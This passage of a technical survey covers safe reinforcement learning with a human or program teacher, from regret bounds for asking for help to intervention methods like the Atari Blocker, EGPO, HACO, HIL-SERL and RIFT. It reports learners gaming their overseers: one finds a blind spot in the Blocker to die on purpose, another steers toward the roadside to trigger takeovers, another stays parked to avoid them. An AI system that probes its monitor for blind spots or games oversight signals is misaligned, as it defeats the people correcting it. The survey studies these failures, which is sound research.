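where A is the number of actions and t measures how much a recoverable error can cost. Regret therefore falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, so halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. Doubling the number of hypotheses, other things being equal, takes one at least 64 times as long to get back to the same bound.

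The teacher can be mediocre. If a safe but slow driver takes the fastest route on only one trip in twenty, the learner can learn that this route is the fastest and take it every time. A learner that always delegated would be as slow as the teacher and wouldn't meet the bound.

The conditions are strict in other ways. A teacher who enters a trap even once in a million visits violates the first condition, because the check depends on the difference between a small probability and zero. The learner also has to know its horizon in advance, since η and the length of the intervals depend on γ. The proof covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas a car on a real road rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice.

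### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) no longer restrict the learner to a finite list of world-models. Their learner considers a countable set, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. Situations don't have to repeat, and what happens next may depend on the whole history.

The learner ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.85. The learner keeps the first two. If plan A has a value of 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, and plan B has values of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner chooses plan B because its worst-case value is 0.5,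 compared with 0.2 for plan A.

Such a learner would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a teacher. To decide whether to defer to the teacher, the learner draws one world-model and one model of the teacher at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that teacher would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. In the example, suppose the imagined teacher scores 0.7, which is 0.2 above the learner's worst-case value. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the learner defers with probability 0.1. The learner asks more often when the teacher might gain more. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

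Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the learner's policy eventually does at least as well as the teacher's and the probability of asking falls to zero. The comparison starts from the learner's current situation, so the guarantee would hold even if the learner had already driven its car into a ravine. Protection against such accidents has to come from a separate theorem.

### Respecting precedent

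According to a separate theorem, if β is high enough, the learner will probably never be the first to make a given event happen. This holds even if nobody tells the learner which event to avoid or is able to describe it.

For an event such as driving onto a frozen lake, one of the learner's models matches the true world exactly until somebody drives onto the lake, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the two programs in the argument about the blue traffic light, no observation before then can change the relative probabilities of this model and the true one, but here that favours safety. With β close enough to 1, the model will very probably stay among the worlds the learner plans for. If it does, the worst-case value of driving onto the lake is 0, so the learner chooses something else, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

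The probability that the learner ever breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires the learner to plan for worlds that cover 99.999999% of its belief. Letting the teacher act alone for a while first would help, because it would raise the probabilities of both the true world and its twin, but it could never raise the twin's probability relative to the true world's. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its initial probability, and describing the event takes 20 bits, the twin remains about a million times less likely than the true world.

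The event must also be simple enough for the learner's models to represent. If it is, the theorem covers even disasters that nobody would recognise until too late. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over relying on the teacher to intervene, because a teacher whose own actions would never lead to disaster may still fail to recognise a plan that would.

The theorem applies equally to harmless events, so a learner cautious enough to avoid every disaster of a given complexity will also avoid anything else of that complexity, however useful, until the teacher has done it.

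The precedent theorem also has a loophole, because it allows an unprecedented event if the teacher makes the final choice. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns 1 and tails only a half. Whatever the value of β, the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen with the teacher alone. In the same way, a learner could drive to the edge of the lake and then hand the wheel to the teacher. The theorem protects the car only if the teacher can still avoid the disaster from there.

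Cohen and Hutter describe their learner as an idealisation. Its calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the results on performance and queries hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the learner will keep asking.

### Giving each action its lowest plausible probability

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues apply similar caution to imitation. Their learner has no reward and needs only a countable list of models of the teacher, not a model of the world. It treats a model as plausible if the model's probability is at least α times the total probability of that model and all others at least as likely. With a smaller α, more models count as plausible.

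For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner queries the teacher with the probability left over. Suppose two models are plausible:

| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the teacher | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Second model of the teacher | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
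| The learner acts by itself | 50% | 30% | 0% | 80% |

The learner asks the teacher the remaining 20% of the time. It never steers right on its own, because one plausible model gives the teacher zero probability of doing so. Once the models agree, their minimum probabilities for the actions add up to 1, so the learner stops asking.

The learner's safety depends on the teacher's true policy being among the plausible models. If it is, the learner's own probability of taking any action is no higher than the teacher's, because it is the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action. The teacher may also take the action when asked, which adds at most q times the teacher's probability, where q is the probability of asking. So an action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the teacher always acted.

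Over a long run, these factors multiply. If the learner had a 1% chance of asking at each of 1,000 steps, the product could reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. An event that the teacher causes once in a million runs could then occur in about 2% of the learner's runs. The guarantee therefore depends on how quickly the learner's probability of asking falls.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of q³ over the learner's whole lifetime is at most

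s = Aα⁻³(24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions and w is the initial probability of the teacher's true policy. Since this sum is finite, questions must become rarer. But a bound on the cubes allows the sum of q itself to keep growing, up to about s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) after t steps, so the product of the factors may keep growing too.

Their main theorem says that events which are unlikely with the teacher remain unlikely with the learner. If the teacher would cause some event within t steps with a very small probability p, the learner causes it with a probability of at most roughly

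t²s/(ln(1/p))³.

The bound is 0 for an event that the teacher would never cause. For any other event, the bound falls very slowly (polylogarithmically) as p shrinks. Doubling the number of zeros in p reduces the bound only about eightfold.

Even in favourable conditions, the result is far too weak for practical use. Suppose there are four actions, the learner starts with a 50% belief in the true policy (w = 0.5), and α is 0.005. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is below about 10^−54,000. Separately, there is a chance of up to α/w, here 1%, that the true policy drops out of the plausible set at some point. The theorem shows that such protection is possible without restarts, even if the teacher acts partly at random and the world changes in any way, but it doesn't show that any particular learner is safe.

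The dependence on the prior is another weakness. α has to be below w, and Cohen and colleagues suggest a few orders of magnitude below, so the bound on the number of questions grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The designer also doesn't know w, because finding it would require knowing the teacher's true policy, which would make imitation unnecessary. Starting with a run of consecutive queries can quickly raise the learner's belief in the true model if the models make clearly different predictions, but it hardly helps if each false model differs from the true one at only one moment.

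The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the agent or the teacher chose it. A client who minds being served by a program rather than a person would violate this assumption.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

A toy experiment in the same paper went much better than the theorem guarantees. The teacher works for a travel agency with three clients, who sometimes want a restaurant. For each request, the teacher answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the learner considers 3¹² models of the teacher, or about half a million.

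A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after a single restaurant without one.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the teacher an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. A client made a request on about three in eight steps, so the learner passed about 4% of requests to the teacher. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to a particular answer for the second client, and the learner used the lowest of these, 11%.

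The proved bound includes the factor α⁻³, which is 10⁴² for the experiment's α of 10⁻¹⁴. The method can evidently do far better than this bound guarantees, at least when the true teacher is one of half a million simple models and the learner can check them all.

### Why a few questions aren't always enough

All three methods update probabilities over explicit hypotheses, which quickly becomes impractical as the hypotheses grow more complex. Maillard and colleagues (2019) avoided this with a learner that asks for rollouts, which are continuations of events from its current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that this learner's regret and number of rollouts can both grow in proportion to time in the worst case, because both depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

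Plaut, Zhu and Russell's approach relies on similarity between situations. At each step, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. The learner never observes these probabilities, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, and it learns only from the teacher's answers. Regret is the teacher's chance of getting through the run minus the learner's, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the run gets longer.

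The paper's central assumption, called local generalisation, is that the teacher's action in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar situation as the right action there. For some constant L, using the teacher's action from state s′ in state s changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. If the teacher brakes for a bend at 60 km/h, braking at 61 should be nearly as safe as whatever the teacher would do at 61.

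This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that any learner whose number of queries grows sublinearly can face a problem in which its regret approaches 1, because the teacher is certain to survive and the learner almost certainly won't.

In one example, a sensor gives a random reading between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range has 10,000 equal sections, each with its own independently chosen safe action. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the probabilities smooth enough to satisfy local generalisation with L = 1. The risk from a wrong action averages only one in 40,000.

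Now suppose the learner takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The answers cover at most a tenth of the sections and give no information about the others. In those, the learner can only guess, even if it knows L and all the sensor readings in advance, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving all these mistakes is about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, so the chance of survival tends to zero.

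The learner fails because the teacher's policy has no pattern. Each section needs its own answer, and longer runs have more sections. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how complicated the teacher's policy can be.

One such limit is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of yes and no. For rules of the form "brake if the speed is above some threshold", it is 1, because no such rule brakes at the lower of two speeds but not at the higher. In the sensor problem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

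The Littlestone dimension, which is stricter than the VC dimension, is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by picking the situations one at a time. For thresholds it is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a speed between the ones already settled. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result when either the Littlestone dimension is finite, or the VC dimension is finite and the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on any small region.

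### Asking when nothing similar has come up

The learner in this positive result combines a standard prediction algorithm with a check for familiarity. The algorithm gives every policy in the class a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the teacher's answers, and proposes an action by weighted random choice. The learner then looks for an earlier state, within distance r of the current one, in which it asked the teacher and the teacher took the proposed action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the teacher.

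The learner can act without asking only if the teacher's earlier answer in a similar state matches the proposed action. If the teacher braked in every similar state and the algorithm proposes to accelerate, the learner asks, even if the road looks familiar. The learner also asks at random moments to keep the weights accurate.

The prediction algorithm keeps wrong proposals rare, and the check limits the harm each one can do. If a wrong proposal passes the check, the teacher has taken the same action in a state at most r away, so by local generalisation the proposal adds at most Lr to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore at most Lr times the number of wrong proposals.

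Hailu and Sommer's robot used a similar distance test in 1998. The theorem shows how to choose r, which should shrink as the run gets longer. If r is too large, mistakes are serious, and if it is too small, hardly anything counts as familiar.

### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

The 2024 paper considered only how to avoid catastrophe. It left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts, using a sublinear number of queries. In a 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues concluded that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret here is again a gap in total reward, not in the chance of survival.

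The proof begins with a learner that sees the teacher's answer after every step and adapts it in three stages. Each stage is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **Fewer answers.** The learner asks at random on about k of the T steps and learns only from those. They are a fair sample, so its error rate on them matches its error rate overall. If the original algorithm makes at most R mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) × R in T steps.
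2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** The learner adds the familiarity check, which limits the harm from each mistake to Lr. The extra questions are mainly those needed to cover the states it visits with regions of radius r.
3. **Earning reward.** The learner stays the same, and a further proof shows that its regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

The third stage splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the teacher would have and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. The first loss is harder to bound. The learner never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the bound from the second stage holds for every definition at once. The proof can therefore define those probabilities as the chances of moving into particular states. A learner that avoids every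 possible catastrophe nearly as well as the teacher must end up in nearly the same kinds of states.

When a single number describes the state, the learner asks at about T^(3/4) random moments and makes about T^(1/4) mistakes. With r = T^(−1/2), the total added risk is T^(1/4) × T^(−1/2), or T^(−1/4), which shrinks as the run gets longer. Multiplying by T gives a sublinear regret of T^(3/4). These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

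For states described by n numbers, regret and queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent rises from 0.75 for n = 1 to 0.95 for n = 10 because the number of fixed-size regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable, so traps aren't the cause.

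The follow-up's algorithm also asks less often than the 2024 paper's, whose queries grew as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). However, the follow-up algorithm's added risk of catastrophe falls a little more slowly.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and must know a class of policies that includes the teacher's. It doesn't need to know L, but it needs a perfect measure of how much the current state differs from earlier ones in ways that affect danger. In the paper's medical example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two spots as alike, and the learner wouldn't ask the teacher. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

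### What each guarantee assumes

The four approaches require different things of the teacher. Kosoy's learner can surpass a mediocre teacher, but only because that teacher never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow a teacher who makes fatal mistakes, but their theorem then guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as that teacher.

| Method | The teacher | What the learner has at the start | The world | Standard of comparison |
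|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never lowers the best long-run value; takes a best action with probability above ε in every state | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth about the world and the teacher | Finitely many states and actions | The best possible policy |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy on the learner's list; must avoid the disaster when asked | Countable lists that include the true world and the true teacher | May depend on the whole history; actual rewards stay above a positive minimum | The teacher, from the learner's current position |
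| Cohen and colleagues | Any policy on the learner's list, including one that is partly random | A countable list that includes the teacher's policy, and an α below that policy's initial probability | May depend on the whole history; treats an action alike whoever chose it | How likely events would be with the teacher in charge |
| Plaut and colleagues, both papers | A fixed policy with no randomness; need not be optimal | A policy class of limited complexity that includes the teacher's, and an exact measure of distance between states | Local generalisation; states not too concentrated if only the VC dimension is finite | The teacher: on the same states in 2024, from the same starting state in 2025 |

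## Letting the teacher watch and step in

The learners in the previous section decide when to call the teacher. A teacher can also watch the learner and take over without being asked when something is about to go wrong, as a driving instructor does.

When a teacher watches and can step in, the learner can explore freely and see where its own mistakes lead, and the teacher stops it before those mistakes do harm. Nobody has to define danger in advance, because the teacher judges each situation as it arises.

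### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2017 on three Atari games and chose one event in each to count as a catastrophe. The events were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. They preferred a Blocker that stopped some harmless actions to one that missed a catastrophe.

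The learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still became good at both. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because the learner could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of dying on purpose, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The Blocker failed to react, presumably because this position looked unlike the others. A learner that gains from a catastrophe can keep trying variations until it finds one that its overseer misses. The researchers then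 spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace the blocking once the human had finished, and found that it couldn't. The learner avoided most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, so it occasionally had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it. The Blocker therefore has to stay permanently.

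The human's working time is the time per judgement, multiplied by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Later in training, the learner attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

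### Taking the wheel and handing it back

Replacing one action is enough in Pong, but a car that has started to leave the road may need several seconds of good driving. DAgger, described earlier, records which actions the teacher would choose while the learner drives, or while control switches at random between them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this is dangerous and also makes the teacher's choices less reliable, because people steer by feeling how the car responds and overcorrect when it doesn't respond to them.

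In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), developed by Kelly and colleagues, a person takes over when they judge that the car is in an unsafe state, keeps full control until it is safe again, and then hands control back. Only these recoveries are added to the training data. They tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles, with a separate safety driver on board. In the final tests, the HG-DAgger policy never hit an obstacle or left the road. The DAgger policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, while the cloned policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions. The survey *Physical AI* reports that a later system, BC-Z, extended such takeovers to many tasks.

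HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did before the takeover, including the mistake that led to it. The learner may therefore learn to recover from unsafe situations without learning to avoid them. Two later methods also learn from the mistake.

### EGPO: a program as the guardian

Expert guided policy optimization, or EGPO, comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. The teacher is a driving program that the researchers had trained beforehand in a simulator, so it can calculate how likely it would be to take any given action. At each step:

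1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The teacher calculates its own probability of taking that action in the current state. For continuous controls, this is a probability density.
3. If the result is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the learner's action.
4. Otherwise the teacher chooses the action, and the program records a takeover.

The car therefore follows a mixture of the learner's and the teacher's policies. Suppose that, before a bend, the learner has a 50% chance of choosing to brake, 30% to coast and 20% to accelerate. The teacher would brake with probability 90% and coast with probability 10%, so with η = 5% it blocks only acceleration. The car then brakes with probability 50% + 20% × 90% = 68%, coasts with probability 32% and never accelerates.

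The learner earns the usual reward for progress along the road even when the teacher is driving. Because the teacher drives well, the learner has an incentive to do something dangerous so that the teacher takes over. EGPO therefore limits how many steps per drive the teacher may control, to 20 in the experiments. It penalizes takeovers, raising the penalty while the teacher's steps exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. On takeover steps, it also raises its estimate of the value of the teacher's action and lowers its estimate for actions the learner would have chosen.

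When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road, and it completed no drives when tested alone. With the limit, it completed 85% of test drives on unfamiliar roads, about the same as its teacher's 86%. The success rate fell to 57% when the teacher stepped in only if the car came too close to another vehicle or the roadside. The researchers attributed this drop to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation.

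### HACO: a person as the guardian

Few tasks come with a program that already does them well. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the program with a person who sat at a steering wheel in front of a driving simulator and pressed a paddle to take over. They call the method HACO. A person can't state the probability of every action, so the takeover rule is simply the person's judgement, written I(s, a) = 1 if the person rejects action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The mixed policy is

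π_b(a|s) = π_n(a|s)(1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a|s)G(s),

where π_n is the learner's policy, π_h is the human's, and G(s) is the probability that the learner proposes something the human rejects.

HACO also does without a reward. The learner gets everything it knows about good driving from the takeovers, in three ways:

- **A preference.** At each takeover step, the program raises its estimate of the value of the human's action and lowers its estimate for the action the learner proposed. It then passes these values back to earlier states, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with rewards, so the learner comes to prefer roads that lead to states where it can act as the human would.
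- **Freedom to vary.** While the human doesn't object, the learner gets credit for keeping its actions varied, so that it explores whatever the human permits.
- **A cost for provoking the human.** On the first step of each takeover, the learner pays 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its action and the human's, with steering and pedal treated as the two coordinates of an arrow. Accelerating when the human brakes costs 2, and braking when the human brakes costs 0.

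The graded cost allows for human reaction time, since a person often takes over a moment late, when the learner may already be correcting its mistake. In a single trial with a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the learner ended up staying at its starting point. Without any cost, it drove straight for the roadside, as in EGPO. The cosine ignores the size of the actions, so a learner that brakes lightly when the human brakes hard incurs no cost, although the preference still favours the human's action.

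Training took about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps, and the human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The HACO learner then completed 83% of drives on unfamiliar roads by itself, compared with 98% for the human. A policy trained to imitate an hour of the same kind of human driving completed 1%, and HG-DAgger completed 4%. The exact differences are uncertain because the researchers ran HACO three times and HG-DAgger only once, with one person supervising each experiment.

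### A bound on the risk during training

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how dangerous HACO's training can be. Let V be the expected number of unsafe actions, discounted by γ in the same way as rewards. Corrected for a slip explained below, the theorem says that

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

The three quantities in the brackets describe the teacher:

- ε is the teacher's action error rate, the highest probability in any state that the teacher's own action leads straight into an unsafe state.
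- κ is the intervention error rate. The paper describes it as the probability that the teacher fails to step in when the learner's action is unsafe. In the proof it is the size of the set of actions that are unsafe and that the teacher would let through.
- K is the teacher's tolerance, the size of the set of all actions the teacher would let through, in the state where that set is largest. If steering and pedal each run from −1 to 1, the whole set of actions has size 4.

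The proof compares the mixed policy with the teacher driving alone. A teacher with an error rate of at most ε causes at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ), discounted unsafe actions. By a standard result, the performance difference lemma, the extra risk of the mixed policy is 1/(1 − γ) times the average extra risk of taking one action from the mixed policy and then letting the teacher drive from there on.

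When the teacher takes over, this extra risk averages zero because the action is the teacher's own, so only the actions that the teacher lets through add to the average. These may be unsafe immediately, which contributes at most κ, or may lead to a state from which the teacher later makes an error, which contributes at most γK × ε/(1 − γ). Adding the pieces gives the bound. The published theorem has ε² in the last term, but the preceding lines of the proof give ε.

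Suppose γ = 0.99, so that roughly the next 100 steps count. The teacher errs on one step in 10,000, misses danger at the same rate, and tolerates a quarter of all actions, so ε = κ = 0.0001 and K = 1. The teacher alone would have V of at most 0.01. The bound for the mixed policy is

100 × (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0099) = 1.01,

or about a hundred times as much. With ε² it would have been 0.02.

A shorter argument gives a bound of 0.02 after all. On any step, something unsafe happens only if the teacher lets an unsafe action through, which has probability at most κ, or takes over and makes an error, which has probability at most ε. The discounted sum of these probabilities over time gives V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 here and doesn't depend on the tolerance. A more tolerant teacher increases the risk only by letting more unsafe actions through, which κ already measures.

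Both arguments treat the size of the overlooked set as the probability that the learner acts within it, which is valid only if the learner spreads its choices widely enough that its probability density never exceeds 1. Suppose the teacher overlooks a range of unsafe steering angles of size 0.0001. A learner that always steers within that range acts unsafely at every step, and V is 100. The shorter bound is correct if κ means the probability that the learner takes an unsafe action that the teacher misses. But that probability depends on the learner as well as the teacher, and the learner in Road Runner raised it by finding the Blocker's blind spot.

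In the HACO experiments, the car had about 30 collisions in 30,000 training steps, with a person watching throughout. If each collision counts as one unsafe action, ε + κ was about 0.001 on average. That is five times the value of ε + κ in the example, and ten times the example's rate for a missed danger.

EGPO's bound has the same form, with ε/η in place of κ:

V ≤ [ε + ε/η + γεK/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

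The teacher allows an action only if its own policy gives that action a density of at least η. If the unsafe actions it allows form a set of size A, the teacher itself chooses one of them with probability at least ηA. The teacher's probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most ε, so A is at most ε/η. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.05, A is at most 0.002. EGPO needs no separate assumption about the teacher's vigilance, because its teacher is a program that checks every action. The gap concerning concentrated actions remains.

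### Physical robots trained with corrections

All the results for EGPO and HACO come from simulators. The best-known system of this kind for real machines is HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to train robot arms to assemble things using camera images (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

For each task, a person first steers the robot by hand to produce examples of success and failure, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The classifier's output is the only task reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the person takes over with a 3D mouse. This happens often at first and less as the robot improves.

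The program stores demonstrations and the robot's practice data separately. It adds corrections to both stores and draws equally from each in every round of training, so the robot trains on corrections more often than on its own attempts. Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that complete the task, because these lead the robot to overestimate how well its own behaviour works.

The table compares HIL-SERL with behavioural cloning from the same amount of human data, for six of the tasks:

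| Task | Training time | Cloning | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive to a motherboard | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a part to a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

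HIL-SERL also took less time per attempt, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6. Live corrections don't explain the Jenga result, because the whip moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The researchers used 30 demonstrations instead. A perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. The robot assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

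Luo and colleagues built a low-level controller that made even random movements safe enough for training, and for tasks involving contact it limited how hard the arm could push. The human mainly saved time by showing the robot a way out of dead ends, so these results don't show that a watching human kept the robots safe. A car on a public road has no controller that makes random steering harmless.

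Later systems are designed to get more out of each correction. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT combines behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning so that the robot needs less practice. HAPO uses takeovers to steer vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements, away from unsatisfactory motions. The same paper criticises such systems for learning each task as a single whole and for not dealing explicitly with changes in what the cameras see. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adjusts the robot's value estimates around the actions people chose. Its experiments cover five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects, each starting from 20 successful demonstrations.

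### What a takeover teaches

A learner can infer from a takeover that something was wrong, but not necessarily what it should have done. The HACO learner that stayed at its starting point had found a reliable way to avoid takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains when this happens.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's takeover rate is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the probability that the teacher steps in. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides, and a weighted sum always reaches its minimum on a corner, an edge or a whole face.

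Pronovost and colleagues call a teacher's interventions informative if all the policies that minimise them earn nearly the same true reward. Suppose a learner can drive well, drive too fast, stay parked, or mix the three. If the instructor steps in only when the car is too fast, any mix of good driving and staying parked has a takeover rate of zero, even if the learner stays parked on nine trips out of ten. The interventions become informative if the instructor also objects to staying parked, because then only good driving has a takeover rate of zero.

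Their remedy, RIFT, starts from an existing policy, such as a clone of the teacher. The learner loses 1 point for each takeover and receives a small penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original policy. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the learner first avoids all takeovers, if that is possible. Among policies that do so, it prefers actions that the original policy was likely to take, which keeps it working towards the original policy's purpose.

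In a simulated moon landing, the teacher stepped in when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that only avoids takeovers, learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. RIFT also handled late takeovers better. As the theory predicts, RIFT gained almost nothing when the researchers gave it an original policy that had learned only to avoid takeovers. In the main tests, the teacher was a program that stepped in when the learner's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test RIFT with people.

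People behave differently from such programs. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 steps of data from eight participants as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or reversed. Participants were responding to a stretch of behaviour rather than a single bad move.

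Their corrections were also far from perfect. Measured by the time needed to finish the task, the average correction was 3.16 times as slow as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for the demonstrations. About 30% of the corrections moved the robot further from its goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. It adds a small bonus to the value of the human's action, whereas HACO penalizes the learner for making the human step in. A bonus could easily bring back the old perverse incentive, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps and would reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two sets of value estimates. The first includes only the task's reward. The second adds the bonus at the takeover step but takes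 all later value from the first, so the bonus never spreads to earlier steps. The bonus fades as takeovers become rare.

Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts to have a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket. A comparison method that combined imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning succeeded in none. When the task was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the comparison method in 30%, though each had only ten attempts. Q-OIL also needed fewer human steps in both tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that HIL-SERL's way of using corrections failed to learn with the smaller amount of practice allowed in their single-arm tests, so HIL-SERL's perfect scores evidently depend on enough practice.

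The finding about timing matters most for safety, because if people wait for a run of poor behaviour before taking over, a learner can't conclude from the absence of a takeover that its last action was safe. But nothing dangerous could happen in these simulations, and the same people might react much faster to a car heading for a wall. Even the best model of their timing was a weak predictor, since more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen.

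### When the teacher doesn't see the danger coming

Cohen and Hutter object to relying on intervention because even a careful teacher may not recognise a dangerous plan, and their objection applies to all these methods. Suppose the learner takes each bend on a mountain descent slightly faster than the last, and no single increase looks alarming. By the time the instructor sees that the next bend is too tight, the car is going too fast to brake for it. The instructor would never have driven that fast, so may never have needed to learn when it becomes too late to brake.

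The Atari results don't resolve this objection, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person with no skill at the game could recognise and avert at the last moment. They expect their method to be less useful for dangers like losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

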